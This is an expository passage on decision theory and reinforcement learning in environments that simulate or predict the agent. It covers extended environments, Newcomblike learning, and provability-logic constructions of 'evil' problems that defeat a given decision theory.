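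Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) present the most general framework in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They start with an obstacle course in which spikes appear when a runner steps on a button. They then imagine a course with no button, where spikes appear if the runner would have stepped on one had it been there. Those spikes will look random to a runner who considers only what has actually happened on the course.

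### Making the agent an input

An ordinary environment μ takes the history and returns the next percept, which is an observation together with a reward. An *extended environment* takes the agent π as a further input. With x for percepts and y for actions:

$$\text{ordinary: } x_{n+1}=\mu(x_1y_1\ldots x_ny_n)\qquad \text{extended: } x_{n+1}=\mu(\pi,\,x_1y_1\ldots x_ny_n)$$

The agent here is a deterministic policy, a function from histories to actions. Because the environment has the whole function, it can compute what the agent would do after any history, including one that never happened. Rewinding an ordinary environment and sending the agent down a second path would not be equivalent, because the agent would remember the first path and might act differently.

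Proposition 6 of the paper gives a minimal example with two actions, a and b, and one observation. Before the agent acts, the environment computes which action the agent would take after an invented history in which it receives a reward of 0, takes action b, and receives another reward of 0. The agent's first reward is 1 if it would take action a, and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0.

One agent always takes a. Another takes a except after the invented history, when it would take b. The invented history begins with b and both agents begin with a, so neither can reach it. The two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment, but in this one the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.

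This doesn't make the first agent better, since an environment that rewarded b after the invented history would reverse the result. But it does mean that we cannot predict how an agent will do in an extended environment, even from a complete record of its behavior in ordinary ones. Knowing that the agent is Bayes-optimal isn't enough either. A policy's expected value in ordinary environments doesn't depend on what it prescribes after histories it can never reach, so both agents could be Bayes-optimal for the same prior.

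These environments may run the agent's source code, but under the paper's definition of a computable extended environment, they must return the same percept for every program that computes the same policy, a condition that *Discrimination* does not meet. These environments therefore pass the replacement test, since the payoff depends on the whole policy but not on the algorithm that computes it.

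Some environments in the accompanying software library don't meet this requirement either. One rewards the agent for acting as it would with half its learning rate, the setting that controls how far each new experience shifts its estimates. To do this, the environment must find and change that setting in the agent's program, but a stored table may have no such setting. An environment in the first version of Alexander and colleagues' paper counts the steps the agent's code takes to reach a decision and rewards quick decisions, so two programs with the same policy can get different rewards.

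### The Tempting Button

In the *Tempting Button* environment, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In a room without one, the environment simulates the agent to see whether it would have pushed a button if there had been one. The agent then gets −1 if it would have and 1 if it wouldn't, regardless of what it actually does in the room.

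An agent that pushes every button gains 1 in a quarter of the rooms and loses 1 in the rest:

$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times(-1) = -0.5$$

An agent that never pushes a button gets the opposite, an average of +0.5 a turn. But whenever one is actually there, pushing it earns extra reward and does no harm later. The blackmail case has a similar structure.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms (Q-learning, DQN, A2C and PPO) in this environment for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated rewards for each action in each situation, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of their actions more directly.

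| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Always push (calculated) | −0.500 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Never push (calculated) | +0.500 |

If an agent pushes with probability p in both the real and the simulated rooms, its average reward is 0.5 − p. By that formula, A2C pushed almost every time, DQN and Q-learning about 95% of the time or slightly more, and PPO about 74%. An agent that decided by tossing a coin would have averaged zero, which is higher than all four.

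The learners went wrong because they correctly learned that pushing earned a reward in the rooms with buttons, and they kept doing it. Nothing they did in the other rooms had any effect, so those rooms gave them no reason to change.

A learning agent's response to an invented history depends on what it would have learned from that history, but training the real agent on it would change the agent. The library therefore lets each environment create fresh copies of the agent and train them separately. Identically trained copies must also act identically, so an agent that uses random numbers might read them from a shared list prepared in advance.

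### Rewarding an agent for ignoring rewards

Another environment looks paradoxical because it rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. After each action, it computes what the agent would have done if everything so far had been the same except that all the rewards had been zero. If the agent would have taken the same action, it gets 1, and otherwise it gets −1. An agent that works this out and ignores rewards on purpose, for as long as doing so keeps earning reward, is ignoring them because of the rewards.

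The formal definition removes the ambiguity by giving the agent a reward of 1 exactly when its action matches the simulated one. An agent that always takes the same action gets 1 every time without understanding anything. A learner that has discovered the pattern from its rewards has more trouble matching its simulated copy, which has seen only zeros and so has not discovered the pattern. Alexander and colleagues also programmed two other readings of "ignoring rewards", one of which counts only positive values as rewards.

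Other environments in the library reward an agent for acting as if history had run backwards, or as if it remembered only the last few turns. In *Crying Baby*, the agent decides when to feed a baby and is rewarded when the baby laughs. A copy of the agent plays the baby and gets its own rewards for being neither hungry nor overfed. The environment can include a second learner of any complexity while its own code stays short, because it runs the agent's program instead of containing a separate one for the baby.

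### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent must examine its own hypothetical behaviour to do well on average across many extended environments. They therefore propose the weighted average as a measure of self-reflection:

$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over the computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward V stays between −1 and 1. Shorter programs get more weight, as in AIXI's prior. The measure adapts Legg-Hutter intelligence, which averages over ordinary environments only. It depends on the reference language. If that language gave nearly all the weight to the environment in Proposition 6, two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment would get different scores.

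They also describe a simple change to an agent, called the *reality check*. Before acting, the modified agent checks that each action recorded in the history is one it would have taken. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it in effect treats the history as unreal and from then on repeats the first action it would have taken. The modified agent acts as the original would on any history it can reach, so the change makes no difference in ordinary environments.

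The modification can make a large difference in the environment that rewards ignoring rewards. A Q-learner's actions depend on its past rewards, so sooner or later it does something it wouldn't have done if all the rewards had been zero. The simulated copy of the modified agent then sees a history containing an action it would not have taken, and from then on it repeats one fixed action. The environment rewards that action and punishes all others, which a Q-learner easily learns.

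The formal measure is not computable, so Alexander and colleagues used 25 environments with equal weights in the January 2022 version of their paper. They also ran each agent in a version of every environment with the sign of each reward reversed, so that an agent that ignored its surroundings would score zero. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

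| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Simple rule | 0.7567 | 0.7146 |
| Q-learning | 0.5395 | 0.5720 |
| DQN | 0.5174 | 0.6072 |
| A2C | 0.6145 | 0.6368 |
| PPO | 0.0696 | 0.3332 |

All four learning algorithms improved, PPO the most. But the simple rule scored highest, even though it does not examine itself. It takes the first action that has never brought a punishment after the current observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute its success to the library's lack of sophistication. They also warn against ranking the learning algorithms by these scores, since they tested each one only with more or less default settings. The scores are therefore weak evidence about self-reflection. The before-and-after comparison is more informative, because the two agents differ only in what they would do in impossible situations.

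Even that gain depends on the choice of environments. For example, an environment could simulate the agent in an impossible situation and punish it for freezing. Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived and expect them to count for less under a natural weighting, but they acknowledge in the final version that nobody knows what makes a reference language natural.

The final version replaced the table with a harder test based on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the agent has several joysticks that all move the cart in the same way, and it is penalized for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if its rewards had all been zero. A second test used the learning-rate environment in the same way. DQN and PPO played 10,000 episodes of each test, with ten random seeds, and the reality check improved both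 algorithms in both tests.

These results are for algorithms that were standard in 2021 and learned each task from scratch, without being told the rules. Their failures are weak evidence about an agent that can read a description of the environment and reason about it.

### Learning by trial and error in Newcomb's problem

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a narrower class of problems and proves more about it. Its practical example is a self-driving car that switches at random between careful and aggressive driving, when other drivers can't tell which it is doing that day. Careful driving may give better results. But if other drivers know that every such car is careful, they may start cutting in front of them. The payoff from driving carefully today therefore depends on how likely the car was to drive carefully.

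They model this with a *Newcomblike decision process*. It has states, actions, rewards and a discount factor, like the usual model in reinforcement learning, but the rewards and the next state may also depend on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whatever the agent then does. The expected rewards are:

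$$\text{one box: } 10p \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p+5 \qquad \text{whole policy: } 5+5p$$

For any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more. But the policy earns the most, 10, when p is 1, and the least, 5, when p is 0.

The learners in the paper are *value-based*, meaning they keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. A learner that keeps trying both actions will find that taking both boxes earns more. As it shifts towards that choice, p falls and the opaque box is full less often. Both estimates fall together, but the gap between them stays at 5. The learner can therefore end up with the worst policy even if its estimates are accurate at every stage.

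Bell and colleagues prove this in general. They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. If a learner increasingly takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. Common methods such as Q-learning produce such estimates if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and the rewards change smoothly with the policy.

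In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one box, because it no longer finds out that taking both pays more. Its policy then only has to be *weakly* ratifiable, which means that all the actions it still takes have equal expected rewards.

Sometimes the loss is much larger. In one of their examples, if x is the probability of taking the first action, the first action gives a reward of −100(x − ½)² + 1 and the second gives −100(x − ½)². The best policy mixes the two almost evenly, with x = 0.505, and gets an average reward of about 0.50. But for any x, the first action gives 1 more than the second, so a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking the first action, which gives a reward of −24.

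A problem can also have several strongly ratifiable policies, some better than others. In a coordination game against an opponent who uses the same policy, each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both strongly ratifiable, so a learner may settle on always choosing b, which gives half the reward.

Every problem of this kind with smoothly changing rewards has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. In *Death in Damascus*, an old puzzle, Death predicts whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for him in the predicted city. In the paper's version, the man gets 10 if he avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half, which earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner, which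 takes the action it currently estimates to be best except for occasional random trials, never mixes evenly between two options and so never settles. Even if it spends half its days in each city, its choice on any given day is nearly certain, so Death can predict it.

Softmax learners do better in such problems. They give each action a probability that rises with its estimated reward, and they favor the actions with the highest estimates more strongly as a parameter called the temperature falls. In a variant of *Death in Damascus* where the best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably learned that policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy.

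However, an agent that fails to settle on a policy does not always earn less. In another of their problems, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses its moves with the same probabilities. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which earns −3 on average. In the experiments, ε-greedy learners kept moving between rock, paper and scissors in longer and longer cycles. Most of the time, such a learner and its opponent are both nearly certain to choose the same move, so they usually draw and the learner earns close to 0.

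Alexander and colleagues got the opposite result for Newcomb's problem. Their first version includes the problem as a short program, and standard learning agents soon learned to take one box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) had also found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility.

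The 2021 results differ because the predictors forecast different things. In Alexander and colleagues' program, the predictor is an identically trained copy of the agent and takes the same action, even when the agent is experimenting. The agent therefore always gets $1 million when it tries one box and $1,000 when it tries both. In Bell and colleagues' model, the predictor has the probability of each action but not the action that will come up, so an agent that usually takes one box can occasionally take both and find the opaque box full. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary environment can represent the problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy. They consider their version more realistic for AI because a program can act almost randomly, and someone with its source code would still know the probabilities.

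### What an ideal Bayesian could learn

None of these learners is a perfect Bayesian. They have no prior over environments, and they learn values for actions from limited information. A perfect Bayesian would remember its whole history and consider every computable explanation of it, so we cannot conclude that it would lose just because DQN or Q-learning does.

Once a particular agent is in place, an extended environment works like an ordinary one. The agent is a fixed input, so its percepts depend only on the history:

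$$\mu_{\pi}(h)=\mu(\pi,h)$$

If the agent and the extended environment are both computable, this ordinary environment is computable too, and a prior over all computable environments gives it some weight. A Bayesian agent can therefore predict everything it will observe and still earn less than a rival. This argument does not cover AIXI, which is not computable.

If a Bayesian agent always pushes the button in the *Tempting Button* environment, it faces an ordinary environment in which every empty room gives a reward of −1. Pushing is the best policy there, because it earns −0.5 a turn while refraining would earn −1. An agent that never pushes earns +0.5 a turn, but it faces a different ordinary environment, in which every empty room gives +1. This result doesn't contradict the theorems about Bayesian optimality, which don't cover environments that respond to the policy itself.

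A Bayesian agent won't necessarily end up pushing, though. Its experience fits the hypothesis that empty rooms always give a reward of −1, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that an empty room gives 1 if the agent left the last button alone and −1 if it pushed. The second hypothesis also describes an ordinary environment, because the reward depends only on past actions. An agent that gave this hypothesis enough weight would try leaving the buttons alone for a while. The simulated agent would then leave them alone too, the empty rooms would start to give a reward of 1, and the agent would have good reason to continue.

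Alexander and colleagues say that an agent that does not examine its own hypothetical behaviour seems unable to notice why the empty rooms reduce its reward. That is plausible for the learners they tested, but an agent with a long memory and a suitable prior could find a pattern that works just as well. Memory does not help in Proposition 6, where the only reward that matters arrives before the agent has acted.

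An agent could instead examine its own program, but *Embedded Agency* describes a problem this creates for an ideal Bayesian. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should therefore know which action it will take, and it has to judge the other actions while certain that it won't take them.

One way around the learning problem is to tell the agent how its payoff depends on its policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, did this for a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it chooses the policy whose worst expected result within the set is best. With a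 predictor of accuracy α, taking one box more often is worthwhile if

$$10(2\alpha-1)>1$$

which means if α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that level and both boxes below it, and the same method also found the best policies in *Death in Damascus* and the coordination game.

This result is not evidence that an agent must abandon Bayesian beliefs to do well in Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. When an infra-Bayesian agent's set of distributions contains only one, its decision rule reduces to maximizing ordinary expected value. A Bayesian agent with the same model would make the same choice if it compared whole policies. The important difference here is that the infra-Bayesian agent evaluated policies, while the value-based learners evaluated one action at a time.

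In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, extend AIXI and try to build the link between agent and environment into the prior. Their agents consider whole universes that contain both the agent and its surroundings, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. This lets them reason evidentially, treating what they do as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Such an agent can expect its copy to choose as it does, and so it can cooperate.

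*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language models can cooperate more when they receive signals that the other player is similar to them. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to questions about Newcomb-like problems.

For the theory to work, each agent's prior must give positive weight to the true universe, which includes other agents that are predicting that agent. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. They prove that agents with such priors come to predict one another consistently, and that their play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. In that state, each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of others. This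 is weaker than a guarantee that the agent earns at least as much as any other agent would in its place, because its beliefs about actions it never takes may be wrong.

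## How to build a fair-looking problem that a given decision theory loses

The predictors described so far model whichever agent is playing. A designer can instead pick one decision theory in advance, work out what an agent that follows it would do, and set the payoffs to penalize that choice. The problem can still look fair because any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff, but an agent that follows the chosen theory earns less than one that follows a simple rival.

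### A trap for everyone

A problem can trap an agent without singling anyone out. Suppose one of two boxes contains $100, and you may open only one. A predictor has simulated you in this same situation and put the money in the box that the simulation didn't choose. If you choose by a fixed rule, the simulation follows the same rule, so you open the empty box. A cleverer rule doesn't help, because the simulation uses it too. Logicians call this a diagonal construction, which takes a procedure's output and does the opposite.

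As in *Death in Damascus*, you do better by tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. If you open the first box with probability p, the simulation does too, and your chance of finding the money is 2p(1 − p). This chance is highest when p is one half, and you then get $50 on average. Ordinary contests have the same structure. A thief tries the combination he thinks you chose for your safe, and guards stand at the exits they expect a fugitive to use.

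Nobody in your place would do better than $50, because the predictor would simulate them too. An agent that never randomises does lose to one that does, unlike in standard environments, where some deterministic policy is always optimal and a Bayesian never needs to randomise. But among decision theories that allow randomising, none has an advantage here. To make one theory lose to another, the designer has to simulate the same agent every time, no matter who opens the boxes.

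### Two problems for timeless decision theory

In 2012, a participant in an online discussion of timeless decision theory (TDT) described two problems that work this way. The participant considered them at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, because the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

In Problem 1, box A contains $1,000. A predictor who always tells the truth says that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and left box B empty if that agent took both. You may take only box B or both boxes.

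A TDT agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that has also run in the simulation. If that output is "both", box B is empty and the agent gets $1,000. If it is "only B", the agent gets $1,000,000, so it takes only box B. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), whose own algorithm was not simulated, can work out that the simulated agent took only box B and that box B is therefore full. It takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An evidential agent can reason the same way. The designer can widen the gap by putting almost $1,000,000 in box A, so that the other two agents get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

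Randomising only makes things worse for TDT. If a TDT agent takes one box with probability q, then box B is full with probability q, and the agent's expected payoff is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1-q)$$

This is highest when q is 1. For any given q, an agent that always takes both boxes expects 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is at least as much.

Problem 2 targets the strategy of randomising. You can take only one of ten numbered boxes. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent in this problem and put $1,000,000 in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it used the one with the lowest number.

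Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the TDT agent takes box i. Its chance of winning is the smallest of the ten probabilities, and since they add up to 1,

$$\min(p_1,\ldots,p_{10}) \le \tfrac{1}{10}$$

The TDT agent does best by taking each box with probability 1/10. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes in box 1, and the agent finds it 10% of the time. Any other agent that can follow this argument takes box 1 and wins every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance would be one in a thousand, and the other agent would still win every time.

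In the two-box trap, the money's location depended on how a coin landed, which nobody could know beforehand. In Problem 2 it depends on the TDT agent's probabilities of choosing each box, which anyone who understands the agent can work out, including the agent itself. But the agent can't use the answer, because if it reasoned that the money was in box 1 and took that box for certain, the simulated agent would have done the same, and the money would be in box 2.

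The problem depends on the tie rule, because if the predictor broke ties by a secret random draw, every agent would have a 10% chance of finding the money. It is also sensitive to tiny errors. If a TDT agent's random number generator slightly favoured some boxes, the predictor would put the money in the box it favoured least, and a rival would have to know the agent's probabilities as precisely as the predictor does to be sure of finding it. Problem 1 has neither weakness, because the chance that box B is full changes smoothly with the simulated agent's probabilities.

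Once the predictor has run its simulations, each problem has a single payoff map, a table listing the outcome of each action.

| Problem | Action | Payoff for any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | Take only box B | $1,000,000 |
| Problem 1 | Take both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Problem 2 | Take box 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Problem 2 | Take any other box | $0 |

The predictor doesn't check which agent is choosing. If we replace the TDT agent in Problem 1 with a stored table whose entry is "take only box B", the table also gets $1,000,000. Both problems therefore pass the replacement test, which the *Discrimination* problem fails.

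The same recipe doesn't always hurt other theories in the same way. If the predictor in Problem 1 simulates a CDT agent, that agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty, and every sensible agent takes both and gets $1,000. In Problem 2, a CDT agent may never reach a decision. As soon as it believes the money is in a particular box, it prefers that box, which gives it reason to think the money is somewhere else.

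### Does the TDT agent face the same problem as its rivals?

Several people replied that Problems 1 and 2 are still versions of *Discrimination*, because each one names TDT. The shared payoff map is a good answer to the charge that someone pays agents according to their algorithm, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. By TDT's account of what a choice controls, a TDT agent in Problem 1 controls the contents of box B and a CDT agent does not. The TDT agent can't get $1,001,000, because if it took both boxes, box B would be empty. Only the TDT agent has to give up $1,000 to keep the box full, and everyone else benefits.

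A causal theorist will reject that account of control and conclude that the TDT agent left $1,000 behind, just as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. But even a causal theorist can accept that any predictable one-boxer will usually find the million in Newcomb's problem, whereas in Problem 1 being a one-boxer helps only if you are the kind of agent that the predictor chose to simulate.

Another complaint is that the agents have different information. The predictor is always truthful, and the simulated agent must hear the same announcement as the real one. But if the simulated agent hears that a simulation has already taken place, then either the announcement is false or there is another simulation inside the first, and so on without end. The predictor could avoid this by saying, "Either I have already simulated a TDT agent, or you are that simulated agent." A CDT agent then knows that it is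 not the simulated one, but a TDT agent can't tell, simply because it is a TDT agent and not because of anything it chose.

A programmer can at least avoid the regress by writing an environment that runs the TDT program on a fixed description of the problem, records the output, fills the boxes, and then runs the visitor's program on the same description. The environment always finishes if both programs do, because neither program receives its own output in advance.

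Other critics thought that a trivial change to TDT would let it avoid losing. Imagine two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment, a line of text that has no effect when the program runs. The predictor simulates Alice and shows everyone her code. Alice has to take one box. Bob sees that the simulated program isn't his own, works out that Alice takes one box, and takes both.

This escape might make TDT do worse on other problems. If a comment is enough to make Bob treat Alice's choice as unconnected with his, the two might also defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. A defender of the escape pointed out that in the prisoner's dilemma, each program faces an opponent identical to itself apart from a comment, so the two have matching problems and should choose alike. In Problem 1, their problems differ because the simulation runs Alice's program, not Bob's.

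That answer seems good, but it works only in narrow cases. If the predictor reveals only that it simulated some TDT agent, Bob can't rule out that it simulated him, and he has to take one box. The predictor can also simulate Bob's exact program instead of Alice's, and then Bob loses to her, so each version of TDT loses on some problem.

A neater trick works for Problem 2. Suppose every TDT agent has a random bit in its source code, and agents with a 0 take box 1 while agents with a 1 take box 2. If the predictor simulated an agent with a 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero probability and the money goes in box 1. If it simulated an agent with a 0, the money goes in box 2. So a TDT agent wins whenever its bit differs from the simulated agent's, which is half the time. A rival that doesn't know the simulated bit can't do better than that. The trick fails if the predictor draws a new bit for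 each simulation, because the simulated agents then sometimes take box 1 and sometimes box 2, and the money goes in box 3.

A later variant avoids the appearance of discrimination by having the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The predictor then fills box B as in Problem 1. The TDT agent takes one box and finds the million if the predictor simulated TDT, so it gets $500,000 on average. The CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $501,000 on average, still $1,000 more than the TDT agent.

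One commenter said that CDT simply makes a mistake here, and that the mistake costs CDT less than it costs TDT. The arithmetic supports this if an agent's choice fixes the output of its simulated copies. If the other theory one-boxes, an agent gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $501,000 by two-boxing. If the other theory two-boxes, the agent gets $500,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. One-boxing is worth $499,000 more in both cases. CDT two-boxes and TDT one-boxes, so CDT gets $501,000 and TDT gets $500,000, but CDT would have gotten $1,000,000 by one-boxing. A rival's higher earnings therefore don't show that the loser could have earned more by choosing differently.

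### The tools of provability logic

Verbal puzzles leave it unclear whether every decision theory has such a problem or only TDT does. Settling this requires exact definitions of "decision theory" and "decision problem". A few years after the puzzles appeared, researchers working on updateless decision theory (UDT) gave these definitions and called this kind of problem "evil". They used provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a logic for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability.

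Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had already used this logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) to design *modal agents*, programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. These agents can cooperate without being exact copies of each other, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

The programs reason by proof to avoid a regress. An environment with a predictor may run the agent's program to find out what the agent will do. If the agent also ran the environment's program, each would keep calling the other forever. The agent can instead look for proofs about the environment without running it.

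The central symbol is the box, □. *A primer on provability logic* explains that □φ means that the statement φ is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The symbol ⊥ stands for a false statement, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and its negation, ¬□⊥, means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory "can prove its own consistency" (*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*). So if PA is consistent, ¬□⊥ is true but PA cannot prove it.

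The logic is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form, so short formulas can replace long arguments about arithmetic. A computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although this can take very long in the worst case.

In this logic, an agent with m actions is a list of formulas A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>m</sub>, where A<sub>i</sub> means "the agent takes action i". A universe is a list of formulas U<sub>1</sub>, …, U<sub>n</sub>, where U<sub>j</sub> means "the j-th best outcome occurs". GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true.

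A decision problem P(a) is a universe with blanks for the agent's actions. A decision theory T(u) is an agent with blanks for the universe's outcomes, and these blanks may appear only inside boxes. That restriction expresses the rule that the agent can reason about its universe but can't run it. A very simple theory with two actions would be:

$$T_1(u)=\Box u_1,\qquad T_2(u)=\neg\Box u_1$$

An agent that follows this theory takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome will occur, and otherwise takes action 2.

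When the theory meets a problem, each depends on the other. What the agent does depends on what it can prove about the outcome, and the outcome depends on what the agent does. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that this circle has a solution. If a formula φ(p) contains p only inside boxes, then there is a formula H, without p, such that GL proves

$$H\leftrightarrow\varphi(H)$$

The double arrow means that both sides are true or both are false. Any two solutions are provably equivalent, so the solution is in effect unique. The boxes are essential because 
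without them an equation may have no solution. For example, H ↔ ¬H has none, since no statement is equivalent to its own negation. But H ↔ ¬□H, which says that H is equivalent to its own unprovability, has the solution ¬□⊥. The theorem also works for several formulas at once. Every theory T therefore has a definite action A in every problem P, given by A ↔ T(P(A)), and a definite outcome.

The same language gives an exact definition of fairness. A problem is *provably extensional* if

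$$\mathrm{GL}\vdash(a\leftrightarrow b)\rightarrow\big(P(a)\leftrightarrow P(b)\big)$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", a and b are agents, and a ↔ b means that they take the same action. In words, GL proves that two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

Not every problem has this property. Suppose a predictor rewards an agent only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1. One agent always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. Both take action 1, but only the first gets the reward, because PA can't prove its own consistency. So a predictor that relies on proofs can treat two agents differently even though they act alike. This can't happen if the agent's actions appear only outside the boxes in P, because the condition in the definition then follows from ordinary propositional logic.

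### The "evil" problem

Take any theory T with at least two actions, in problems with at least two outcomes. The idea is to give the best outcome to an agent that acts differently from T and the second-best outcome to an agent that acts as T does. The construction begins with a template that compares two actions, a for the agent in the problem and b for the one T would take:

$$F_1(a,b)=\neg(a\leftrightarrow b),\qquad F_2(a,b)=(a\leftrightarrow b)$$

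Any other outcome has the formula ⊥, so it never occurs. Exactly one of F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> is true whatever a and b are.

The next step is to find out what T would do. That looks circular, because T's action depends on the problem and the problem depends on T's action. The fixed-point theorem supplies a list of formulas B such that GL proves

$$B\leftrightarrow T\big(F(B,B)\big)$$

The theorem applies because every blank in T is inside a box, so B is inside a box wherever it appears on the right. The designer now puts B in the second slot of the template and leaves the first slot open for the agent:

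$$P(a)=F(a,B)$$

B is now a fixed list of formulas, with no blanks for the agent in the problem. Putting B in the open slot gives P(B) = F(B, B), so B ↔ T(P(B)). This condition defines T's action in P and has a unique solution, so B is what T does in this problem.

The outcome for T is therefore F(B, B). The first formula, ¬(B ↔ B), is false, and the second is true, so T gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes some other action makes the first formula true and gets the best outcome. Since a appears only outside boxes in F(a, B), the problem is provably extensional. No modal decision theory can be the best on every extensional problem, including the modal version of UDT.

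For example, the simple theory described above takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome will occur. In its evil problem, the best outcome requires the agent to act differently from itself, so B<sub>1</sub> is equivalent to □⊥. Assuming PA is consistent, it doesn't prove this, so the agent takes action 2. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome in the same problem.

The statement "action 1 brings the best outcome" is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The payoff map is fixed, and a person who accepts that PA is consistent can work it out, but an agent that relies only on proofs in PA can't. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom would solve this problem, but the resulting theory would have its own evil problem.

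Modal agents do not randomise, and one commenter suggested that the evil problem would disappear if they could toss coins that the universe can't observe. The ten-box problem is a reply to this suggestion. If a problem has N options and the prize is on the one that a given theory is least likely to take, that theory has at most a 1/N chance of winning.

### What the winning rival knows

The commenter who had earlier proposed a standard of optimality for decision theories thought the UDT agent lost only because the CDT agent could compute for longer. The CDT agent has to predict the UDT agent to work out its own best move, so it needs more time to think. A CDT agent that may think for eleven years can therefore beat a UDT agent that may think for ten. The UDT agent could do equally well if somebody told it what the CDT agent had decided. On this view, the CDT agent wins because it knows something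 the UDT agent doesn't, so its win doesn't show that CDT is the better theory.

This is convincing for a rival that reasons about the problem. But the commenter soon noticed a variant of Problem 1 in which telling the losing agent the winner's answer doesn't close the gap. The predictor fills box B according to what a UDT agent does *after hearing* that the CDT agent takes both boxes. The hint is true, but the UDT agent can't profit from it. If it copied the CDT agent, the simulated UDT agent would also have taken both boxes after hearing the hint, and box B would be empty.

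The rival in the formal proof always takes the same action, without any deliberation. It wins because its designer chose the right action for it or because it was lucky, like the agent that always went Right in environment B. Its success refutes the claim that some theory earns the most on every extensional problem, but is poor evidence that anyone should prefer the rival's way of deciding, since the rival gets the second-best outcome in the evil problem built against it.

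Problem 1 is harder to dismiss this way because CDT and EDT are general theories, not ones chosen for this problem, and they win by correctly working out what is in the box.

### The symmetrical ultimatum game

The essay *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* reaches a similar conclusion without formal logic. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a collective name for theories such as TDT, UDT and FDT. In the essay's game, two players each name a positive whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

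Suppose the decision problem is to play this game against an LDT agent. A rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9, because the LDT agent sees that the rock will not change its demand and so names $1. A second LDT agent can expect at most $5, because the two players are in the same position and so have the same expected payoff, and at most $10 is available. According to the essay, a CDT agent gets only $1, because the LDT agent names $9 of the $10.

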